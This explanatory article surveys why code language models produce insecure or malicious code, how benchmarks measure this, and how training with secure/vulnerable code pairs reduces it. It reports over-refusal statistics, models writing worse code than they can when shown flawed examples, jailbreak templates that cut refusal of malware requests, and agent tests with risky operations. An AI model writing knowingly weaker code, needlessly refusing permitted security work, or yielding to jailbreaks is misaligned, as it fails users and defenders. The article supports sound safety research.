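# Training code language models to avoid unsafe completions

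## What unsafe completion is and where the tendency comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. Source code is text, so these models can also write software, and programmers use them for anything from finishing a line to building a whole application. An *unsafe completion* is either insecure code that a model writes for an ordinary request or harmful code that it writes for a malicious one. Researchers have tried various further training methods to reduce both, and how well these methods can work depends partly on why models write unsafe code.

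### How a coding model learns

A code-specialised model is a language model trained mostly on source code, or a general model trained further on code. Well-known examples with downloadable parameters include Code Llama, StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. General-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude series, are trained on prose and code together. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats the two as alternative strategies, with general-purpose models offering breadth and code-specialised models scoring better on coding benchmarks. The categories overlap, since general models also train on a great deal of code and popular coding tools use them.

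Both kinds start with next-token prediction. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, set out the usual formulation: given a prompt X, the model assigns a response Y = (y₁, …, y_T) the probability

P(Y | X) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and writes the response one token at a time by sampling from these conditional probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the negative log-likelihood, −∑ₜ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), on text that people have already written. Nothing in that sum depends on whether the code runs, let alone on whether it resists an attack. A flawed line that programmers often write in a given situation gets a high probability for the same reason a sound one does.

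*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained Codex. The team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They filtered out files that looked machine-generated or malformed, but did not test for security, and trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on the remaining 159 GB.

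Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good answers so that it responds to what a user asks instead of just continuing the text. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce example answers. Refusal training adds harmful requests for which the example answer declines the task. Too much of it produces over-refusal, in which the model also declines harmless requests.

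### Insecure code and harmful code

Suppose a programmer asks for a web page that greets visitors by name, and the model writes this:

```python
@app.route("/welcome")
def welcome():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return "<h1>Welcome, " + name + "</h1>"
```

The page works for a visitor named Maria, but the function inserts the name into the page unchanged. An attacker can send someone a link in which the "name" is a small script, and the victim's browser will run it as if it came from the site. Replacing `name` with `escape(name)` in the last line fixes this, because the browser then displays the characters as text. Both versions pass a test that uses only ordinary names, so a developer who checks whether the page works will see no difference.

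The flaw is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weakness types that the MITRE Corporation maintains. Other entries that recur in this research are CWE-22, path traversal, where a user reaches files outside the permitted folder, and CWE-89, SQL injection, where user input changes a database command. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) defines a vulnerability as a code flaw that could expose sensitive information or let an attacker exploit the code.

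Researchers detect these flaws mainly with static analysers and exploit tests. A static analyser searches the source code for weaknesses without running it. Bandit, a simple one for Python, parses each file into a syntax tree and checks the tree for constructs often linked to vulnerabilities. Static analysers flag some harmless code and miss some real flaws. An exploit test runs the program and tries a specific attack, such as requesting the welcome page with a script as the name and checking whether the page returns the script unchanged. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, point out that a successful attack proves the flaw exists, but other attacks could still work when one fails.

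Harmful code written for a malicious request is a different problem because the user wants the damage. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives two example requests about keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. One request is to explain how a keylogger works, and the other is to write one in Python that saves its log to disk. Young (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, stresses the difference in severity. Someone still has to turn an explanation into software, whereas a model that complies with the second request may return a program that works without changes.

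Insecure code remains common. Yan and colleagues describe an early study in which about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on a descendant of Codex, wrote for 54 hand-made scenarios was vulnerable. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports an average of roughly 30% for several code models on a first attempt, and *SecDrift* (2026) reports 11.6% to 16.1% for five models that answered every prompt with code. These figures should not be read as a trend, because each study set its own tasks.

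### What the training data can explain

The usual explanation is that training rewards plausible continuations, public code contains flaws, and most examples of refusal are in prose. The first part follows from the training objective described above. The other two are claims about data, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Public code contains flaws. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit over 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public training collection, and it flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. Some of those will be false alarms. Public code also includes deliberately harmful code. *The Stack* (2022) warns users that its 3-terabyte public code collection was not fully scanned for malware. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) checked that collection's successor for vulnerable and buggy files and described quality control in such collections as still severely lacking.

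A model learns what tends to follow in a particular situation. If most public examples of one task share a flaw, the model is likely to write the flawed version whenever that task comes up. Models can therefore write insecure code at higher rates than the overall share of six per cent would suggest.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traces one such case. A popular way of writing a small file server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, permits path traversal. The pattern emerged around 2010 and spread through a tutorial document, programming courses and an answer on the forum Stack Overflow with over 758,000 views. A few developers raised the alarm, but others concluded that the code was safe after testing it with a browser, which cleans up the malicious address before sending it. Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed the flaw by running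 exploits against 1,756 public projects. They then asked popular chatbots for the same kind of server, and 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable. After they asked the chatbots to secure the code they had just written, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. Specifying a secure server in the original request left 56 of 80 vulnerable.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, and it rules out the idea that models write insecure code merely because nobody asked for secure code. It does not show that removing the pattern from the training data would have removed it from the answers. Xia and Alalfi tested this directly by training two copies of a small model, CodeT5, one on all the functions and one only on those that Bandit had passed. They compared the copies on five prompts, but most outputs from both were too broken to judge. On a database lookup, the copy trained on the filtered data used the safe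 form of query and the other did not. That is only one prompt, and Xia and Alalfi themselves call the support weak.

The datasets used to teach refusals contain few coding examples. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) searched PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, for malicious coding requests and found 744. Because safety training typically takes thousands of examples, it used another model to write variations, bringing the total to 2,000. This dataset may not represent the large companies' private collections, whose contents are unknown.

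### The 2021 experiment with buggy prompts

If models imitate their context, bad code in the prompt should lead to bad code in the answer, even from a model that can write better code. Chen and colleagues tested this on Codex in 2021 using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. The buggy code usually ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer.

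Chen and colleagues then posed 158 problems under three conditions. Before each problem, the prompt contained three solved examples with correct code, three with the subtle bugs, or no examples. They drew the examples at random from the 30 and never included the problem the model was about to solve. Some prompts also included the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

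Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap only slightly. The model also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues published these pass rates only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size. In the ordinary setting, the largest Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on a single try.

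Chen and colleagues interpret the result as misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can give A and can tell when users want A and when they want B. A model that cannot produce A is incompetent, which is a separate problem with a separate remedy. Codex could produce better code, since it did so after good examples. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would also teach it to detect the instruction, which is reasonable, but they did not demonstrate it.

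They also considered another possible explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that the model was not really capable of writing good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had modelled the bugs on common mistakes.

The bugs in this experiment were functional errors. Chen and colleagues predicted that insecure prompts would also yield insecure code, but they had only indirect evidence for this. In a separate test, they had Codex models generate about 30,000 samples of code to set up encryption, and a significant fraction used clearly insecure settings. Larger models did not reliably do better across a tenfold range of sizes. This pattern is better explained by a habit learned from the training data than by a lack of ability, although encryption settings are a narrow test.

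Sun and colleagues ran the missing experiment in November 2026, using coding agents, which are models with tools for exploring a project, editing files and running commands. They selected 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code there and had the agents write it again. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, which followed a safe pattern in one version of the project and an unsafe pattern in the other. The task was otherwise identical. The exploit test was an input known to crash the flawed program.

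All five agents wrote less secure code when the neighbouring code was unsafe, with security scores falling by 35.4 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. In a second setting, agents built web applications next to other applications they did not need to consult. Compared with having no neighbours, unsafe neighbours lowered scores by 3.4 points and safe ones raised them by 4.4. So agents imitate both safe and unsafe code, and do so much more strongly when the task forces them to read the code around them.

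When asked to review their flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average, so ignorance cannot explain most of these failures. The agents also attributed their choice to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases, but a model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found a contrary result. It drew 200 vulnerable functions at random from a public database and gave models either the flawed or the patched version. Models given patched code reproduced the flaws no less often. The studies may disagree because they selected examples differently. Sun and colleagues picked places where the neighbouring code did the same kind of job as the missing code, so the safe version contained the check the agent needed. Random sampling does not provide that match. If this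 explanation is right, a safe example helps only when it is closely related to the task.

### The misaligned-bias hypothesis and its rivals

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed in *CodeAttack* that safety training mainly uses natural language. They proposed that models acquire a "misaligned bias" during code training, meaning a tendency to prioritize completing code as asked over avoiding a safety risk.

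Under this hypothesis, code training does more than lead models to copy flaws. It also changes how they behave when completing a request conflicts with safety. The clearest test would compare two copies of one model with the same refusal training, one of which also had extra code training. The hypothesis would be well supported if the copy with extra code training complied with more harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful, and if the difference grew with the amount of code training. Equal compliance would count against it.

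Such pairs are hard to find ready-made. Shahid and colleagues compared general models with related code-specialised ones: Llama 2 with Code Llama, and Mistral with Codestral. But Codestral has 22 billion parameters to Mistral's 7 billion, so the second pair differs in size as well as specialisation. Developers may also change the safety training between releases.

In the most recent comparison, *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, October 2026), code-specialised and general models complied with insecure instructions at similar rates, 77.4–88.6% and 84.1–92.3% respectively. This is evidence against the hypothesis that code specialisation causes unsafe completion. It doesn't rule out code training in general as a cause, because general models also train on code and the ten models tested were small, with light safety training.

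Imitation seems enough to explain insecure code. It predicts the file-server case and the effect of neighbouring code in both directions, without assuming that completion takes special priority over safety. The cause is less clear for malicious requests. Coder-specialised models refuse harmful questions in prose more often than matched requests for programs, which could reflect either a gap in the refusal examples or a preference for completing code. These explanations predict different results from training on a moderate number of refusals to coding requests. If the cause is a gap, the model should also learn to refuse kinds of request absent from the new examples. If code training has instilled a stubborn preference for completing, the refusals should generalise poorly or wear off when developers train the model on more code.

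### Why one training target will not do

The right answer to the request for a welcome page is a welcome page that escapes the name. A refusal would add nothing to a count of vulnerabilities, but it would be useless to the programmer. *SecDrift* reports that DeepSeek R1 had flaws in only 1.8% of the code it wrote, but it wrote code for only 43% of the prompts. Training for this kind of request therefore has to aim for code that both works and resists attack.

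Refusal training is poorly suited to that aim. Munir and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a disallowed request, but insecure code looks like any other code. Models that learn to react to alarming words also refuse legitimate requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of 2,390 conversations, all from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. Words such as "exploit" or "payload" raised the refusal rate to 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for equivalent requests without them.

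When a request is malicious, training that rewards secure, working code would push the model in the wrong direction, because a keylogger without security flaws is a better keylogger. The desired response is instead a refusal or safe partial help, such as an explanation of how keyloggers work and how to detect one. Partial help matters because, as *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) argues, also refusing to explain security would hurt teaching, research and defence.

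In some requests, it is unclear which target applies. Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could easily write code that encrypts every file in a folder and its subfolders. Backup tools and ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, both need that routine. The code can be identical in both, so the training examples have to teach the model to use any evidence of the purpose in the request and its context.

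## Measuring unsafe completions before training

Before training a model to avoid unsafe completions, a developer needs to measure its behavior using the same prompts and sampling settings that they will use after training. For ordinary requests, they measure how often the code works, how often it is secure and how often it is both. For malicious requests, they measure how often the model refuses. They need a separate set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal. They need all of these measurements because training can improve one result while making another worse.

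### Working code, secure code and code that is both

The usual measure of whether code works is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a task passes all its functional tests. To estimate it, a tester draws n answers per task, where n is at least k, and counts the c answers that pass. *SoK* combines this with two measures from CodeGuard+, an earlier benchmark. They also use sp, the number of answers that pass both the functional and the security tests. Averaged over all tasks:

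pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − sp, k) / C(n, k)

secure@passk = 1 − C(c − sp, k) / C(c, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction in the first formula is the chance that k answers drawn from the n all fail. With k = 1, the formulas reduce to c/n, sp/n and sp/c. Secure-pass@1 is the share of tasks whose code both works and resists attack. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) call this func-sec@1 in *CWEval*. Secure@pass1 is the share of working programs that are also secure, and it is undefined for a task with no working program.

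Suppose a model answers 100 tasks once each, and a security check gives these results:

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program works | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Program is broken | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Counting only alarms gives a security rate of 67%. The joint score is 42%, and secure@pass1 is 42/70, or 60%. The alarm-based rate is higher because it counts 25 broken programs as secure. Broken programs often raise no alarm. For example, an empty function contains no vulnerability, and an attack on a web application that never starts cannot succeed. *SoK* leaves out standalone security rates for this reason.

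Secure@pass1 can also mislead when a method breaks code. *SoK* tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval with and without a prompting method that makes the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. With the method, secure@pass1 rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but pass@1 fell from 84.9% to 59.7% and the joint score fell from 60.5% to 57.1%. In one task, the model replaced the requested encryption mode with a more modern one, and the decryption program could no longer read the result.

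The joint score also depends on k, the number of tries the model gets at each task. Peng and colleagues drew 100 answers per task from Code Llama 7B, which scored 13.76% for a single try and 58.41% for the best of 50. A programmer usually takes the first answer, so k = 1 is the better measure of risk. The score for k = 50 is closer to a measure of ability, although with so many random tries some successes will be luck. A wide gap between the two scores suggests that the model can write the secure version but seldom does, and further training is more likely to fix that than a missing skill.

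Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, report the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which gives partial credit for code that partly works:

Safety = (1/N) ∑ᵢ sᵢ

ESR = (1/N) ∑ᵢ fᵢ · sᵢ

Here N is the number of tasks, sᵢ is 1 if the checker marks program i as secure and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is the fraction of functional tests the program passes. A secure program that passes three tests out of four adds 0.75 to the sum for ESR and nothing to the joint score. ESR is therefore never lower than the joint score on the same answers, and it overrates a model that writes many secure programs that only partly work.

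ESR is still far stricter than the Safety rate, which is based on a count of alarms. Wu and colleagues measured Code Llama 7B before and after ProSec, a form of preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. On the CyberSecEval benchmark, Safety rose from 64.45% to 77.00% while ESR fell from 20.96% to 9.64%. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so the team used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade how well each program met the request. The exact ESR depends on those grades, but grading noise is unlikely to explain a fall of more than half.

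### Four benchmarks for insecure code

CWEval and BaxBench run the generated code and attack it, whereas CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec rely on static analysers.

CWEval consists of 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE types. Each task supplies a function signature and a precise description of what the function should do. The description never mentions security, but it includes the facts that make security relevant, such as that a web address comes from a user. Peng and colleagues wrote at least two solutions to every task, one that passes all the tests and one that works but fails a security test. The pair proves that the task has a secure solution and that a functional test would not expose the flaw.

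CWEval tests a program's security by running it and checking what happens. A time limit catches programs that an attacker can cause to hang. For C, CWEval compiles the code with a tool that reports any access outside the permitted memory. For SQL injection, it checks whether the data is intact after the attack.

Current models still have trouble with these tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 programs in all. In all seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Some of the newest models also did worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses, and the same weakness was much riskier in some languages than in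 others. A baseline should keep separate scores for each weakness and language, because an average can rise while one of them gets worse.

*BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Each task is to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The testers first run functional tests, then attack the applications that pass. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeed against around half of these applications.

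Weak models produce few working programs whose security can be tested. In *SoK*, Qwen2.5-14B had a pass@1 of 12.8% on BaxBench, a joint score of 3.8% and a secure@pass1 of 30.0%, or about 50 working applications, 15 of them secure. With so few programs, secure@pass1 could easily shift by several points by chance, so a small change after training is weak evidence that the training had an effect.

The insecure-code test in Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) starts from vulnerable code in open-source projects. The model receives either the lines that preceded the flaw or another model's summary of the vulnerable function, and then writes its own version. A static analysis tool called the Insecure Code Detector checks the result. Peng and colleagues say the summaries are often vague, which makes it hard to tell what a correct answer would be.

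CodeLMSec looks for vulnerabilities in code written by models that testers can access only through prompts and answers. It uses CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, to detect insecure code. Like CyberSecEval, it does not check whether the code works.

The two static benchmarks can give quite different results for the same models, so a percentage of secure code means little without the name of the benchmark. *PurpCode* (2025) ran several models on both, replacing CyberSecEval's detector with CodeGuru, which it describes as more accurate. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B were almost level on CyberSecEval, with 67.5% and 68.1% secure code, but scored 57.8% and 78.1% on CodeLMSec. The prompts and the analyser both differed between the two tests, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

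### Exploit tests and static analysers

A static analyser looks for patterns its developers anticipated, so it can miss the same flaw written another way. Peng and colleagues give the example of a function that should accept a web address only if it belongs to a trusted site. A CodeQL rule searches for a few unsafe ways of comparing the text, such as checking only how the address begins. The rule caught two vulnerable functions, missed two slightly different ones and flagged one that was secure. An exploit test submits a hostile address and checks whether the function accepts it, so the result doesn't depend on how the code is written.

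Static analysers can miss many flaws. In a check of GitHub Copilot code for SecurityEval, another static benchmark, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while human reviewers found it in 73.84% (cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues). Relying on CodeQL alone would have put the share of samples free of the weakness at over 80% instead of about 26%. CyberSecEval's detector does better, finding 79% of the flaws that human reviewers marked.

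Incomplete code is also difficult for CyberSecEval's analyser to process. When Peng and colleagues ran the analyser on the 1,916 vulnerable samples used to build the benchmark, it flagged only 562. Many of the samples are fragments with syntax errors or missing libraries.

Training could change these errors, and a before-and-after comparison would cancel them out only if they stayed constant. A model that learns to avoid code that matches an analyser's rules may keep writing the same flaws in forms the rules miss.

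*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) notes that exploit tests take a long time to run and that many test cases are needed before anyone can be confident of catching security bugs. Experts also have to write and verify the tests, which is largely why CWEval has only 119 tasks. The joint score is an upper estimate of how much code is secure, because untested attacks may still work, but it is a better headline figure than a count of static-analysis alarms. Static analysis is most useful as a supplement, for weaknesses that have no exploit test and for code that cannot run on its own.

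### Refusing malicious requests

None of the scores above reveal what a model does when the user wants to cause harm. For that, a tester needs a set of malicious requests and a comparable set of harmless ones:

refusal rate = malicious requests refused / all malicious requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reports that the first release of CyberSecEval included 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, spread evenly over ten categories of attacker behaviour. The second release added a False Refusal Rate, which measures how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones. XSCode also tests for over-refusal.

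*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning et al., 2024) introduced the first benchmark designed specifically to measure whether models refuse to write malicious code. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 473 prompts built from malicious software on GitHub. These models are now old, so their refusal rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between types of prompt is still useful.

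Of the prompts, 282 were text descriptions of the program the user wanted. The other 191 contained malicious code, and the model had to fill in a missing part or translate the program into another language. On average, the models refused 40.36% of the text prompts and 11.52% of the code prompts. GPT-4 refused 53.90% of the text prompts and 8.90% of the code prompts.

GPT-4 also labelled the responses, counting an answer as a refusal if it declined the harmful part and offered something harmless instead. The researchers checked a sample of 269 responses by hand and found that GPT-4 had identified all 60 refusals but had wrongly counted five other responses as refusals. These errors are too few to explain the difference between text and code.

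The result appears to support the misaligned-bias hypothesis that models prioritize completing code over avoiding harm. However, the two groups of prompts differed in more than their format.

The text and code prompts differed in wording. Eighty of the text prompts named the attack, and the models refused 60.80% of them. Another 102 described what the malicious program should do without using such words, and the models refused 28.43% of those. The remaining 100 added a jailbreak template, which is text designed to bypass a model's safety rules, and the refusal rate was 36.18%. Counting only the 102 plainly worded descriptions narrows the gap in refusal rates between text and code from 29 percentage points to 17.

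The tasks also differed in how much code the model had to write. In the text prompts, the user asked for a whole malicious program. In the completion prompts, the user already had one, and the missing part averaged 3.8 lines. A model might treat filling in those lines as a smaller contribution to the harm. The models also refused 15.36% of completion requests but only 7.29% of translation requests. If the tendency to continue code were the main cause, completion should have produced the fewest refusals, because it is the task closest to how the models were first trained.

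Chen, Ning and colleagues suggest that length is part of the explanation, because the code prompts were longer and refusals became rarer as prompts grew. Their figures do not establish this, because the percentages for the length bands add up to 100. They show how refusals were distributed across the bands, not how often the models refused within each one. For translation, prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the data but 22% of the refusals, so the models refused these prompts more often than average, contrary to the suggested trend.

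### When code drew more refusals than prose

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern. It tested 19 models as agents that could run commands on a computer. The main part of the benchmark has 4,050 test cases covering 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file. The team started with risky operations in Python, then used a model to rewrite them in Bash, a language for operating-system commands, and in ordinary prose.

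The agents worked inside an isolated container, and a script then checked the result. For example, if the task was to delete a file, the script checked whether the file was still in the folder. This separates an agent that refused from one that tried and failed. Guo and colleagues report that agents rejected risky operations less often when the request described them in prose than when it contained the code.

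In RedCode, the agents did not reject the code versions less often. RedCode is the better-controlled comparison of formats because the underlying operation stayed the same, so this result is strong evidence against the idea that safety training fails whenever a dangerous request is written as code.

This result does not refute the misaligned-bias hypothesis as a whole. RedCode's main part tests whether agents run risky code, while RMCBench tests whether models write it. A snippet may also show a dangerous command more plainly than a summary does. Both results fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, that models may be too willing to comply when the task is to write code, whatever form the input takes. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same malicious program with two different requests, one to extend the program and one to do something harmful with it that requires only prose.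 RMCBench does not include this comparison.

RMCBench provides limited evidence about how code training affects refusal. Llama 2 13B refused 68.79% of the text prompts and 19.37% of the code prompts. Code Llama 13B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, refused 48.58% and 4.19%. These lower rates are consistent with code training weakening refusal, but Meta may also have changed the safety training. The other code-specialised model in the study, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, had the second-highest refusal rate of all 11 models, so code-specialised models did not always refuse less.

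### Why refusal rates from different collections do not compare

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reviewed thirteen prompt collections in 2026, including RMCBench and RedCode. They range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and the review concludes that their refusal rates measure different things even when they share a name.

Refusal rates depend partly on how a prompt presents the request. MalwareBench found that models refused an average of 60.93% of its 320 requests for malicious code, but only 39.92% when the same requests were rewritten using eleven jailbreak methods. Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 requests that look innocent but tend to make models insert links to scam sites. The best response to such a request is ordinary code without the link, which a refusal rate does not count as a success.

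Attack success also depends on the setting. JAWS-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents, found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model worked as an agent as when it only answered a prompt. The reliability of the labels is also uncertain, because none of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of how far independent raters agreed on what counted as a refusal. Averaging across collections does not help, because the result would mostly reflect which kinds of prompt researchers happened to publish.

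Mixing requests for code with requests for knowledge distorts the measurement particularly strongly. Coder-specialised models refuse requests for knowledge more often than requests for code, and an unpublished study that the review cites found gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across thirteen of these models.

AdvBench, one of the thirteen collections, has 520 prompts, of which 129 ask for executable code. A model that refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 30% of code requests would score about 75% on AdvBench and 30% on a collection made up entirely of code requests, such as RMCBench. If further training raised its refusal of knowledge requests to 100%, its AdvBench score would rise to about 83%, even though it would write malware as often as before.

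Two sets of labelled prompts now let testers count requests for code separately from requests for knowledge. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* used five language models to label 3,133 prompts from four collections by majority vote. The published set has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. Young and a co-author later expanded the pool to 6,675 prompts from eight collections, including 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge.

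The second panel of judges kept only one model from the first, yet the two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the prompts both labeled. The distinction therefore does not depend much on which models apply it. However, all the judges were language models, so their agreement would not reveal a shared mistake.

To set a baseline, a developer can draw a fixed sample of each kind, add a set of harmless security requests and record the refusal rate for each of the three sets. Prompts with jailbreak templates need a separate count because a model may learn to recognise the template without getting better at recognising the request inside it.

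## Fine-tuning on secure and insecure versions of the same code

The simplest way to train a model to write secure code is to show it a vulnerable program and the repaired version of the same program. Training raises the probability of tokens the repair added and lowers that of tokens it removed. Since both programs do the same job, the difference between them shows which choice made the code insecure.

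Public software repositories contain many pairs of vulnerable and secure versions of the same code. Programmers save each change as a commit, with a short message describing it. A commit that fixes a security flaw provides both the vulnerable code and its secure replacement.

### SVEN: a learned prefix for an unchanged model

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained on such pairs without changing the model's weights. Their method, SVEN, learns two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A prefix is a short sequence of vectors that the model treats as its internal record of earlier text, and it adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters. A developer who wants safer output attaches the secure prefix.

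Training makes the two prefixes differ only on code that a fix changed. Elsewhere, a penalty keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. He and Vechev used 803 hand-checked pairs in Python and C/C++, covering nine CWE types. On CodeGen-2.7B, an early code model, the secure prefix raised the share of programs that CodeQL passed from 59.1% to 92.3%. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval fell by about a sixth, from 14.0% to 11.7%, though He and Vechev call such reductions minor.

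### How SafeCoder mined its pairs

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, a method that applies the idea to ordinary fine-tuning, which does change the weights. The paper also automated the search for pairs, because checking commits by hand had limited SVEN to a few weaknesses and languages.

He and colleagues started with over 145 million commits from public GitHub projects. A quick filter left about 150,000 commits that changed at most 40 lines in two files and whose messages contained keywords for a particular weakness. CodeQL analysed about 25,000 of these and failed on the rest, mostly because software libraries were missing. The researchers accepted a commit if CodeQL found a given type of weakness in the project before the change and none of that type afterwards.

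That left 1,211 fixes. Two weakness types dominated, so the team removed some of their examples and cleaned the data. The final dataset has 465 samples across 23 CWE types and six languages (counting C and C++ as one), or about one sample for every 310,000 commits.

GPT-4 then wrote a short instruction for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to write the secure version even when the user doesn't ask for it.

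### The mask and the two losses

One of SafeCoder's pairs answers a request for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure version contains `bits=2048` and the vulnerable one `bits=1024`, which is below the recommended minimum. The rest of the code is identical.

SafeCoder compares the two versions token by token and builds a mask for each, with mₜ = 1 where a token differs and 0 where it does not. The mined programs average 367 tokens, and the changes cover about 9% of them. With X as the instruction, s as the secure program and v as the vulnerable one, the losses are:

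L_sec = −∑ₜ mₜ log P(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

L_vul = −∑ₜ mₜ log(1 − P(vₜ | X, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁))

L_sec is the usual negative log-likelihood, computed only on the changed tokens. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which grows as the model assigns more probability to the vulnerable token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of loss, and *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes its use to reduce repetitive text.

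Suppose the model gives the token `1024` a probability of 0.9 where the code sets the key length. The unlikelihood loss is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to −ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.105. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's raw score, which is its score before conversion to a probability, equals the token's probability. Training therefore pushes the score of `1024` down nine times as strongly at 0.9 as at 0.1.

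Without the masks, L_sec would raise the probability of the code both versions share while L_vul lowered it. Removing the masks cut StarCoder-1B's security rate from 92.1% to 79.9%. Keeping the masks but dropping the unlikelihood loss cut the rate to 87.0%. For Phi-2, a general model with 2.7 billion parameters, the rate fell from 90.9% to 80.3% without the masks and to 79.0% without the unlikelihood loss.

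### Mixing in ordinary instructions

A model trained only on security fixes could lose other skills, so SafeCoder mixes the fixes with ordinary instruction-tuning data in a single run. Each training step draws a sample from the combined data. The loss is L_sec + L_vul for a security pair and the usual loss over the whole answer for an ordinary request.

He and colleagues added SVEN's 803 pairs to their own 465, making 1,268 samples. For ordinary data, they used 33,000 coding requests with code-specialised models and 18,000 chatbot conversations with general ones. They duplicated rare security samples until every combination of weakness and language had at least 20 samples, or 40 for general models.

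They tested each model on 60 short coding tasks, drawing 100 programs per task, discarding those that did not parse or compile and checking the rest with CodeQL. The comparison is with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning alone:

| Model | Secure without SafeCoder | Secure with SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1 without | HumanEval pass@1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
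| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

He and colleagues describe this as security for free, which slightly overstates the result. HumanEval scores fell for all six models, though by less than three points each. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, one model's score fell and the others held steady or improved.

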